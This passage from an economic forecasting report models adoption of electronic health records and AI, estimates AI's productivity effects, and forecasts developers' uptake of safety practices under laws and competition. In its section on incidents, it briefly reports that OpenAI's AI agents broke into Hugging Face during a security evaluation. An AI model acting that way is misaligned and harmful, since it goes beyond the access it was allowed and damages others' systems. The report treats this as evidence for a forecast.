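American doctors' adoption of electronic health records shows how policy changes can affect a diffusion forecast. *Predicting the Adoption of Electronic Health Records by Physicians* (2006), by Ford, Menachemi and Phillips, fitted Bass curves to six earlier surveys of practices with ten or fewer doctors. It forecast that adoption in these practices would reach its maximum in 2024, ten years after President George W. Bush's target date for universal adoption. *Resistance Is Futile* (2009), by Ford and other colleagues,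 revised the forecast using data up to 2007 and predicted that about 47 per cent of doctors in small practices would have electronic records by 2014.

That same year, Congress offered doctors up to $44,000 each through Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, if they made meaningful use of electronic records. Doctors who didn't would later face lower payments. According to the National Center for Health Statistics, the share of office-based doctors with any electronic record system rose from 42 per cent in 2008 to 83 per cent in 2014. The 2014 figure was 36 percentage points above the revised forecast.

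The forecast may have been better than it looks, because the 83 per cent includes doctors in large practices, who generally adopted sooner, and counts any electronic system. Only about half of office-based doctors in 2014 had a system that met the Center's definition of a basic one, with functions such as ordering prescriptions and viewing test results. By that measure, the forecast of 47 per cent was nearly right. Ford later worked on *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* (Kharrazi, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018), which tracked functions more closely by applying the Bass model to what hospitals' systems could do.

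It is also hard to tell how much the subsidies raised adoption. The Center's figures for any system were 18 per cent in 2001 and 29 per cent in 2006. A logistic curve through the 2001 and 2008 figures, with a ceiling of 100 per cent, reaches 67 per cent in 2014, which would leave 16 points that the subsidies could account for. A curve through the 2006 and 2008 figures reaches 80 per cent and leaves only 3. Adoption had sped up before the law passed, and nobody can observe whether the faster growth would have continued without the money.

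A Bass curve can fit adoption data closely even when its parameters misstate what drove adoption. *Adoption of Electronic Health Records (EHRs) in China* fitted Bass curves to surveys of American hospitals from 2008 to 2017, and the fit was very close. The ratio of imitation to outside influence, *q* ÷ *p*, was at least 15 times as high for American hospitals as for comparable Chinese ones. But American hospitals also received federal subsidies in those years, which count as an outside influence. Because the money arrived when some hospitals already had electronic records, its effect could easily have shown up in the estimates as imitation. A forecaster who used the American *q* for a country without subsidies would then greatly overestimate how quickly hospitals there would copy one another.

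Entering a policy as a change in *p* on a stated date would be safer. If F is 0.42, *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.25, adoption grows by (0.01 + 0.105) × 0.58 = 6.7 points a year. A subsidy that raises *p* to 0.09 increases growth to 11.3 points. When the payments end, *p* falls back to 0.01, but the users gained during the subsidy continue to attract others through *q*.

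## Turning adoption into productivity and output

An adoption curve shows how many firms use AI, but not how much more they produce as a result. Economists usually bridge the gap with a task-based calculation, which treats the economy as a long list of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where firms adopt AI × cost saving per task

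A task is "exposed" if AI could help someone do it much faster. Each task counts in proportion to what the economy spends on it, and the gain is in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). This is the general calculation with exposed tasks as N, adoption as *a* and the saving as *e*.

### Why the multiplication works

The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. When a small part of the economy becomes more efficient, the whole economy gains in proportion to its spending on that part. Suppose a country spends £100 producing everything it makes, including £5 on bookkeeping. If AI makes bookkeeping 20 per cent cheaper, the same output costs £99, and the spare £1 pays for about 1 per cent more output (5 per cent × 20 per cent).

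The spare £1 consists of bookkeepers' time and office equipment, so the theorem holds only if these are put to equally valuable uses elsewhere. If the bookkeepers stay unemployed, the gain is smaller. The saving also has to be small relative to the economy. Once bookkeeping costs almost nothing, reducing its cost further adds hardly anything.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this method to estimate AI's effect on American productivity over ten years. He took three inputs from other people's research:

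- **Exposure:** 19.9 per cent of tasks, from ratings of what language models could speed up.
- **Adoption:** 23 per cent of the exposed tasks, from a study of how often automation would pay for itself within ten years.
- **Saving:** 27 per cent of labour costs, the average of an experiment in customer service (14 per cent) and one in professional writing (40 per cent). Labour makes up just over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4 per cent.

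The product of 0.199, 0.23 and 0.144 is 0.0066, a rise of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53 per cent because the experiments covered fairly easy tasks, and he expects AI to help less with harder ones.

The study behind the 23 per cent was about computer vision, such as software that inspects products for defects. Nobody had measured the same share for language models, so Acemoglu had to assume that the two would be similar. Here is his calculation with only that number changed:

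| Share of exposed tasks where firms adopt AI | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 23% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% |
| 50% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 2.9% |

The estimate is therefore a projection that depends on a chosen level of adoption, although people often quote it as a finding about AI. But the last row shows that faster adoption alone would not add 10 per cent to productivity in a decade. Critics who expect a gain that large have to argue that AI can help with more tasks or save more on each.

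### The OECD's slow, medium and fast scenarios

Economists at the OECD disagree with Acemoglu on all three inputs. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, applied the method to each sector of the American economy and estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual total factor productivity growth. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, extended the work to the rest of the G7.

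They assume a gain of 30 per cent per task, the average of the three most precise experimental results. They consider this cautious because some experiments with programmers found gains of up to 56 per cent. Unlike Acemoglu, they don't multiply this figure by labour's share of costs, a choice that nearly doubles the result. They argue that someone who finishes a task sooner also frees the computer and the office for other work. This is reasonable if a law firm uses the time to draft more contracts, but less so if it cuts staff and keeps paying rent on unused office space.

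Between 50 and 80 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI in finance, computing and other knowledge-intensive services, compared with 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. The low end of each range assumes the language models of 2023 on their own, and the high end adds software built around those models.

In each scenario, Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI adoption follows the path of an earlier technology. The productivity figures below are for the G7 countries that gain most, such as the United States and Britain.

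| Scenario | Technology copied | Adoption ten years after its breakthrough | AI capability | Added labour productivity growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | 23% | Language models of 2023 | 0.4 points |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | 40% | The same models with added software | About 1 point |
| Fast | Mobile phones | 60% | The same models with added software | 1.3 points |

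AI starts from a different level in each country, so its projected adoption doesn't exactly match the earlier technology's. In the leading countries, adoption reaches about 30 per cent by 2034 in the slow scenario and about 60 per cent in the fast one. Projected productivity gains in Japan and Italy are only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year, because both countries have lower adoption and smaller knowledge-intensive sectors.

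A rough calculation comes close to the OECD's results. Suppose 30 per cent of a country's tasks are exposed in the slow scenario and 50 per cent in the fast one, both round figures within the OECD's ranges.

- **Slow:** 30% exposed × 30% adoption × 30% gain = 2.7 per cent over ten years, or 0.27 points a year.
- **Fast:** 50% exposed × 60% adoption × 30% gain = 9 per cent over ten years, or 0.87 points a year.

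Filippucci and colleagues then multiply by 1.5, because higher productivity encourages firms to buy more equipment, which raises output per worker further. That gives 0.4 and 1.3 points.

The scenario names are slightly misleading, because capability changes along with the speed of adoption. With fast adoption but only 30 per cent of tasks exposed, the same arithmetic gives 0.8 points. So adoption alone accounts for less than half of the difference between the slow and fast results.

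The 9 per cent in the fast scenario is nearly 14 times Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent. The gap is the product of three differences of similar size, with exposure 2.5 times as high, adoption 2.6 times as high and the gain per task 2.1 times as high.

The OECD also counts firms as adopters only if they use AI intensively in their core business. By its estimate, about 4 per cent of American firms did so in 2024, while 9 per cent used AI for any purpose. Putting the Census Bureau's recent figure of 24.6 per cent into the OECD's formula would overstate the gain, because that figure includes firms that use AI only for minor tasks, such as drafting an occasional email.

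It's unclear which scenario AI adoption is following. The later paper *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) notes that adoption rose by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the European Union and the United States. If it stays on that kind of S-curve, it will reach about 60 per cent in ten years, as in the fast scenario. The paper still treats the medium scenario as central, because using AI in core work requires better data, new skills and reorganisation. That seems sensible, since trying AI is much more common than relying on it.

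### When other countries adopt AI too

A country can gain from AI that its own firms don't use. If AI makes American software and financial services cheaper, a Mexican manufacturer that buys them has lower costs. But Mexican firms that sell similar services face cheaper competitors.

Suppose a country spends 10 per cent of its income on imported services that AI makes 10 per cent cheaper. Its people can then buy about 1 per cent more. If the country also earns 5 per cent of its income by exporting such services, and has to cut its export prices by 10 per cent without becoming more productive, it loses 0.5 per cent of its income, which is about half of the gain.

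*AI Meets Trade* estimates AI's effect on income using a world trade model that covers 76 countries and 45 sectors. Filippucci and colleagues feed each sector's productivity gain into the model, let prices adjust, and measure real income per person, which includes the effect of import and export prices. Across OECD countries, AI adds 0.03 to 0.4 percentage points a year to income growth in the slow scenario, 0.1 to 0.95 in the medium one and 0.2 to 1.2 in the fast one. Unlike the earlier papers, this one counts only gains from future increases in adoption, so the figures are not directly comparable.

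Cheaper imports account for up to half of the gain in the OECD's Latin American and central and eastern European members. Filippucci and colleagues tested whether a country could rely entirely on cheaper imports by switching off AI adoption in one country at a time. Each country still benefited from the imports but lost export income, so its overall gain was modest. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even those that gain least would add about 0.7 points a year to labour productivity growth instead of about 0.1.

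Firms may also learn from foreign suppliers how to use AI. When Filippucci and colleagues assume strong learning effects, the productivity gains of some Latin American countries triple. The assumed effects are larger than earlier research on innovation has found, so this result is closer to an upper limit.

Adoption estimates are least reliable for countries without good surveys. The statistical model of adoption puts intensive AI use in India at 0.04 per cent of firms. Other surveys suggest that adoption there is about 50 per cent higher than in the United States, so Filippucci and colleagues also try 9.3 per cent, more than 200 times as much. They mostly discuss results based on the higher figure. A global uptake scenario therefore has an uncertain starting point.

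### Goldman Sachs and the 7 per cent

The most widely quoted large estimate is that AI could raise world GDP by 7 per cent. It comes from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs.

They assumed that AI could perform 13 of 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and excluded jobs that are mainly physical or outdoors. On these assumptions, AI could do a quarter of the work in the United States and 18 per cent worldwide. When they changed the difficulty limit or assumed that AI could work with robots, the American share ranged from about 15 to 35 per cent.

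Hatzius and colleagues wrote that AI could "eventually" raise output by 7 per cent, but gave no date. They also estimated that American labour productivity would grow just under 1.5 percentage points a year faster for the ten years after widespread adoption. They assumed that people whose work AI speeds up would use at least some of the spare time productively, and that people who lose their jobs would find new ones.

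The evidence cited for faster growth comes from studies in which labour productivity grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster at firms that adopted AI early than at other firms. This evidence is fairly weak because the studies covered older kinds of AI, and early adopters may be better managed than other firms or expect to benefit more.

Goldman Sachs didn't use Acemoglu's formula, but putting its estimate in the same terms makes their assumptions easier to compare. If firms adopt AI for all of the 18 per cent of work it can do, a 7 per cent rise in output requires a gain of about 39 per cent on that work.

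| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Adoption | Gain per task | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% in ten years |
| OECD fast scenario, rough version | 50% | 60% | 30% | 9% in ten years |
| Hatzius and colleagues, world | 18% | 100% | 39% (implied) | 7%, no date |

Goldman Sachs assumes the lowest exposure of the three, and its estimate is large because it assumes complete adoption. The bank's *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* still assumes that AI automates about 25 per cent of work in rich countries, but it includes a timetable for adoption, and the boost to American growth is only 0.4 points by 2034. A planner who enters 1.5 points from 2026 onwards therefore assumes that adoption is already nearly complete.

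### What the calculation leaves out

All these estimates start from tasks that people already do. If a small museum has never paid for a Finnish translation of its guidebook, a free AI translation benefits Finnish visitors but adds nothing to the formula, because the museum had no translation costs to save. The estimates also omit entirely new products and firms that organise themselves around AI from the start. Some new uses are harmful, however. Filippucci and colleagues mention cyberattacks and Acemoglu's example of manipulative algorithms, which can earn money while making people worse off.

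Slow sectors can also hold back the total. Suppose an economy spends £50 on software and £50 on nursing, and its people always want the two in equal amounts. AI then doubles productivity in software but leaves nursing unchanged.

| Software productivity | Cost of the original output | Total output for £100 | Software's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original level | £100 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Doubled | £75 | 1.33 | 33% |
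| Doubled again | £62.50 | 1.60 | 20% |
| Unlimited | £50 | 2.00 | 0% |

The first doubling of accountants' productivity raises output by 33 per cent, but the second raises it by only 20 per cent, because people now spend most of their money on nursing. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it limits growth in the same way as in the GATE model. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci and colleagues subtract it from the direct gain in each sector, then add an offsetting gain because cheaper accounting also lowers a carmaker's costs. The Baumol effect is strongest when AI helps only a few sectors, demand barely responds to prices, and workers can't easily move between sectors. It would be weaker if robots extended the gains to manual work.

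*AI Meets Trade* also doesn't model the delay between adoption and gains, though it acknowledges that reorganisation can cause one. Suppose firms get nothing from AI for five years after adopting it, and adoption in the OECD's fast scenario is 25 per cent in 2029 and 60 per cent in 2034. Only the firms that had adopted by 2029 would be benefiting in 2034, so the gain would be 50% × 25% × 30%, or 3.75 per cent, rather than 9 per cent. The rest would come later. A five-year delay with no benefit is probably too pessimistic for software, but even a shorter delay matters in a ten-year forecast.

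The largest omission is further progress in AI. The OECD's exposure figures describe the language models of 2023, and even its "expanded" version only adds software to them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that differing assumptions about progress explain much of the disagreement over AI and growth. Low estimates are based only on recent models, while the highest assume self-improving artificial general intelligence.

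METR's time horizon has grown rapidly, so it is hard to defend the assumption that the share of tasks exposed to AI will stay fixed. Suppose AI comes to help with 70 per cent of tasks and saves 50 per cent on each. With 60 per cent adoption, the gain is 21 per cent. With Acemoglu's 23 per cent adoption, it is only 8 per cent. Slow adoption therefore removes most of the benefit of better AI, but the smaller gain is still 12 times his original estimate. Hulten's theorem is less reliable for savings this large, so these totals are only a rough guide.

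### What happened when programmers used AI

Programming is a good test of the gain per task, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. A 2026 article from the MIT Sloan School of Management reports on research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

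The obvious explanation is that writing code is only one part of producing software. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a 30 per cent rise in releases is what one would expect if coding had taken up 36 per cent of the work:

time per release = 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77

1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.3

In this example of the Baumol effect within a single company, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent, because deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval would take as long as before.

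The choice of measure makes a large difference to a forecast. An increase of 180 per cent in coding activity means each piece of code takes 64 per cent less work, while 30 per cent more releases means 23 per cent less work per release. If programming accounts for 2 per cent of an economy's costs, the 64 per cent saving implies a national gain of 1.3 per cent and the 23 per cent saving implies 0.5 per cent. Releases are the better measure, but they may still overstate the benefit if nobody wants the extra software.

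*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) shows how such a bottleneck develops inside one company. The company had set a "2x" target, and the number of pull requests per developer roughly doubled. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it is accepted. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

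The company kept up partly by doing less human checking. Quality didn't obviously suffer, since the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. That is reassuring about mistakes people notice quickly, but it is weak evidence about security flaws that might stay hidden for years. A forecaster should be careful about counting all of the extra output as a productivity gain if some of it came from dropping a safeguard.

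After allowing for size, changes written by AI also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than the same developer's other changes that month. They may have been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so AI isn't necessarily the cause. Still, an estimate based only on the time spent writing code would leave out this delay.

In an experiment outside programming, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. Teams with AI produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, but the all-human teams produced better images. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that AI caused the difference. But making an advertisement is a short, self-contained job, so the experiment can't show how much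 more a whole marketing department would achieve with AI.

National statistics are harder to interpret. In March 2026, the economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised American data had begun to show signs of gains from AI, though he had seen none before. Such data can eventually rule out extreme scenarios. An extra 1.3 points a year would resemble the computing boom of 1995 to 2005, which added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth, but Acemoglu's 0.07 points would be too small to distinguish from ordinary revisions to the data.

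### From the share of firms to the share of tasks

The 30 per cent rise in software releases happens to match the OECD's gain per task. A gain of that size is equivalent to a 23 per cent cost saving, which is a reasonable starting point for a scenario, though work other than software may benefit less. The adoption curves from the previous section also need adjusting, because a firm that uses AI doesn't use it for every exposed task. The table assumes that half of all tasks are exposed and that adopting firms are typical of the economy.

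| Adoption scenario | Firms using AI in August 2035 | Gain if they use it for a third of exposed tasks | Gain if they use it for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 48% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle | 73% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Fast | 94% | 3.6% | 7.2% |

Here the slow scenario with deep use produces slightly more than the fast scenario with shallow use. How thoroughly firms use AI can matter as much as how many of them use it. Executives spend so little of their working time with AI that using it for even a third of exposed tasks would probably be a large increase for many firms.

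## Forecasting the adoption of safety practices

An AI developer can publish a safety policy and hardly follow it, just as a firm can buy AI and hardly use it. The forecaster therefore has to define what counts as following a safety practice before forecasting *b*, the share of developers that follow it.

### What to count

The best data are on frontier safety frameworks. In these documents, developers say which dangerous abilities they will test their most advanced models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what they will do if they find them. A forecaster could draw separate curves for developers that have published a framework, those that follow theirs, and those whose measures prevent harm.

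Published frameworks are easy to count. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 developers that had one in December 2025. All 12 are among the 20 companies that promised to write one, so 60 per cent of those companies had done so. Sixteen of the 20 made the promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Of the remaining eight, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including the French developer Mistral. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

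The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a similar share, five of nine leading developers (56 per cent). The figures agree partly by chance, because the index leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which have frameworks, and includes the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which have none and aren't among the 20 signatories.

All 12 frameworks describe safeguards for released models, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight, and plans to bring out a model's full abilities during testing in only seven. Adoption among the 20 signatories was therefore between 35 and 60 per cent, depending on what a framework must contain to count.

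It is harder to find out what developers actually do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade the nine developers. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers from five of the companies, which the institute couldn't verify. No developer scored above C+ overall. For forecasting, the facts behind the grades are more useful:

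| Practice | Developers, out of nine | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Has published a safety framework | 5 | 56% |
| Has published a whistleblowing policy | 2 | 22% |
| Publishes both its models' standing instructions and a specification of how they should behave | 1 | 11% |
| Has run trials on whether its flagship model helps people cause harm | 0 | 0% |

Anyone who judged safety practices in general by published frameworks would greatly overestimate adoption of the other three. The zero in the last row may reflect a decline, since METR mentions that Anthropic ran trials of this kind on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

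The choice of practices also favours some kinds of developer. Mistral, which came last, releases models that anyone can download and modify. It told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Chinese developers may do more than their published policies suggest, because they tend to respond to government standards and draft rules instead of making voluntary commitments.

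There is even less evidence on whether the measures prevent harm. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) describes implementation of frameworks as mixed. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that pre-release tests don't always predict how a system behaves in real use. A developer could therefore follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model.

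### Developers, models or uses

An adoption rate depends on the denominator as much as on the practice. Suppose ten developers offer 40 models between them. The two largest each pay for outside tests of only their best model, and those two models handle 60 per cent of all requests. Then 20 per cent of developers follow the practice, 5 per cent of models have been tested, and 60 per cent of use involves a tested model.

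The right measure of adoption depends on the harm. For everyday errors, such as bad medical advice, the share of use is best, because the harm grows with the number of requests. For help with a biological weapon, the share of models may be more informative, because anyone planning an attack will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, even if hardly anyone else uses it.

### A curve with laws and losses

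METR's first comparison of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three, and METR (2025) counted 12 in March 2025. If those three were the only ones in August, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 20 fitted to the two counts has a growth rate of 3.7 per year. The curve predicts 19 frameworks by December 2025, but there were still 12.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. By METR's count, all of that growth came in the first three months. The companies that signed in Seoul had promised to publish them before a summit in Paris in February 2025. That deadline explains the sudden rise and subsequent plateau better than an S-curve does.

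Safety practices need a different model because they often cost the developer money or time and mainly benefit other people. A firm that finds AI useful has its own reasons to keep using it, but a developer may drop a costly test as soon as the outside pressure eases. Extending the Bass model with terms for laws and losses gives a better starting point:

yearly change in *v* = (p + qv)(K − v) − λv

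b = c × g + (1 − c) × v

The first equation gives *v*, the share of developers that follow the practice voluntarily, and the second adds the effect of a law. Each part has a separate meaning:

- **Outside pressure (p):** customers, accidents and lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death claims against developers, which give them a financial reason to act.
- **Imitation (q):** developers copying one another. The first company published a framework in September 2023, and the later ones share many of its elements.
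- **Ceiling (K):** the highest share that would ever adopt the practice without a law.
- **Loss (λ):** the share of followers that give the practice up each year.
- **Coverage (c) and compliance (g):** the share of developers that a law covers, and the share of those that obey it. Before the law takes effect, *c* is zero and *b* equals *v*.

In the earlier example of outside testing, where a law doubled the share from 30 to 60 per cent, the second equation gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. This assumes that without the law, the covered developers would have tested at the same rate as the others. If the largest developers already test voluntarily, the law raises the share by less.

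The table applies the model to a practice that 10 per cent of developers follow in 2026, with *p* at 0.05, *q* at 0.4 and a ceiling of 80 per cent. The law takes effect in 2028 and covers half of developers, 90 per cent of whom comply. All the values are illustrative.

| Scenario | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law, no losses | 42% | 71% | 78% |
| No law, 10% of followers drop out each year | 33% | 51% | 57% |
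| No law, 30% drop out each year | 20% | 26% | 27% |
| Law, 10% of voluntary followers drop out each year | 61% | 71% | 74% |
| Law, 30% of voluntary followers drop out each year | 55% | 58% | 59% |

Without a law, adoption levels off well below the ceiling, once developers drop the practice as fast as others adopt it. Many of the developers without the practice have tried it and stopped, so a forecaster who sees adoption settle at 27 per cent might wrongly conclude that they had no use for it. With the law, switching between the two loss rates changes the 2040 figure by 15 points instead of 30, because the developers the law covers can't drop the practice.

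### When developers drop a practice

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped one of the best-known commitments in the field, its pledge under the Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

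A count of published frameworks would have missed this change, because Anthropic had a framework both before and after it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A forecaster therefore has to track individual commitments and recheck them whenever a developer issues a new version.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. METR had found conditions for halting development at eight of the 20 signatories, including these four. Excluding them cuts the share with such conditions from 40 to 20 per cent, although the number of published frameworks hasn't changed. Some of these changes predate METR's count, which included any stated condition, however weak, so the drop doesn't accurately measure one year's losses.

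The rate at which developers drop a practice, λ, probably depends on how much they give up by keeping it. No developer left METR's list between March and December 2025, so λ for publishing a framework was zero over those months. A developer gives up much more by keeping a promise to stop developing a profitable product. A forecast that used the same λ for every practice would therefore underestimate how many developers keep publishing safety documents and overestimate how many keep a promise to pause.

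Companies that use AI can also drop precautions. Staff at the software company in the previous section reviewed a smaller share of code changes while use of AI was rising quickly. A forecaster who assumed that safety practices spread along with the technology would have expected that share to rise.

Abandoning a practice doesn't always reduce safety. If a developer replaces a weak test with a better one, adoption of the old test should fall. The forecast should therefore record what replaces a practice as well as when it ends.

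### Laws with dates

Laws are the easiest part of the forecast to place in time, because they usually come with a start date. They differ in which curve they affect:

| Law | Relevant date | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework |
| The EU's AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2026 | Developers risk penalties for neglecting their safety obligations |
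| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Adds a second large American state with duties for developers of the most advanced models |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Independent auditors check developers |

According to METR, the California law requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" their framework, so a developer that ignores its own framework takes a legal risk. But developers still write the framework themselves, and one with vague thresholds is easy to comply with. Outsiders now mostly have to trust that developers do what they promised, but the Illinois audits could make this much easier to check.

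The change may start before the law takes effect. The Future of Life Institute found that developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A forecaster could represent this by raising *c* gradually over the year before the law takes effect, instead of all at once.

Adding a separate step for each law would be a mistake, because the laws mostly cover the same large developers. If California's law covers half of all developers and New York's covers the same half, *c* stays at 50 per cent. The second law mainly makes the practice harder to abandon if the first is repealed or weakened. Compliance also needs separate evidence, because a state can fine a company that has offices and customers there but has much less influence over a foreign developer whose model people can download for free.

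Governments can also change behaviour without passing a law. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the request of the American government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. An informal request like this can work within days, but officials do not have to repeat it for the next model, so it belongs in *p* rather than *c*.

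### Incidents and pledges

Accidents can raise *p* suddenly. With the values in the model above, when 10 per cent of developers follow a practice, voluntary adoption grows by (0.05 + 0.04) × 0.7, or 6.3 percentage points a year before losses. If a serious accident raises *p* to 0.30, the rate rises to 23.8 points. Public attention usually fades, so *p* should fall again unless the accident leads to a law.

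September 2026 looks like an example of an incident contributing to the adoption of safety practices. In July, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The timing suggests that the incident contributed, but the companies also faced new laws and growing political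 pressure, so nobody can say how much of the change it caused.

The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all of which already had safety frameworks. If they keep their promises, the accord will make safety practices more thorough at these companies but won't spread them to others. Of the nine developers in the index, the four without a framework didn't sign.

A pledge also counts as adoption only once the company carries it out. The Seoul commitments are a rough guide to how often companies keep such pledges. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. At the same rate, three or four of the six companies in the White House accord would have an external auditor after about a year and a half. The number could easily be higher, since these are large companies that have already written frameworks, or lower, because an audit is more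 intrusive than publishing a document.

### Does competition reduce safety?

The strongest theoretical reason to expect losses comes from Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who modelled an AI race in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's *s* is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

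A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between the teams. If no team knows how capable any of them is, including itself, the best choice for each, given what the others do, works out at

s = μ ÷ (n × e)

up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With μ at 1 and *e* at 0.5, two teams choose full safety. Four teams choose 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and eight choose 0.25.

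All four teams would be better off if everyone chose full safety. Each would still have a one in four chance of winning, with no risk of disaster. No team does this alone, because it would probably lose to a less careful rival. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, partly because a team that knows the race is close has more to gain from reducing its safety precautions.

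The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised clauses in developers' policies that let them relax their precautions if competitors don't take similar ones. Such clauses make developers more likely to drop a practice at the same time. Suppose eight developers each have a 10 per cent chance of dropping a practice in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least four drop it in the same year is about 0.5 per cent. If the other seven will drop it that year once any one of them does, the chance is 57 per cent.

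Some safety work makes a product more useful, whereas the model assumes that safety always slows developers down. A bank won't let an AI system move money if it often does things the bank didn't ask for, so a developer that prevents this may gain customers. Lawsuits can also make carelessness expensive for the company that causes the harm. These incentives are weaker for a catastrophe, where the damage could be far more than any company could pay.

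The model also allows only one winner. If several developers can sell similar systems for years, each loses much less by arriving a month late and has less reason to take risks. The leading developers are among the more careful ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest grades in the index, while DeepSeek, which wasn't among the ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to grade, received an F. This is only weak evidence that competition encourages safety, since the leaders also have more money and attract more public attention.

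Finally, competitors can agree to act together or accept a law that binds them all. Twenty carmakers made such an agreement on automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is likely. An agreement removes the disadvantage of moving first only if each company can check that the others are keeping to it. Independent audits would allow this checking, which is a reason to expect them to reduce λ for other practices as well.

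A scenario can most reasonably assume that competition has little effect on safety practices that need few resources and a large effect on those that delay a release. A forecaster could assume a low rate of abandonment when no rival is close behind and a high one when several developers are nearly level.

### How quickly car safety features spread

Records of the adoption of safety measures go back much further for cars than for AI. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) tracks features from their first appearance on a few American models to their spread across the cars on the road.

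| Feature | First offered | What pushed it | New models with it as standard, 2023 | Cars on the road with it, 2023 | Forecast date for 95% of cars on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | Law from 2011 | 100% | 80% (standard or optional) | 2034 |
| Rear cameras | 2002 | Law from 2018 | 98% | 57% | 2040 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | Voluntary pledge for 2022 | 78% | 28% | 2045 |
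| Curve-adaptive headlights | 2004 | Neither | 15% | 7% | After 2050, if ever |

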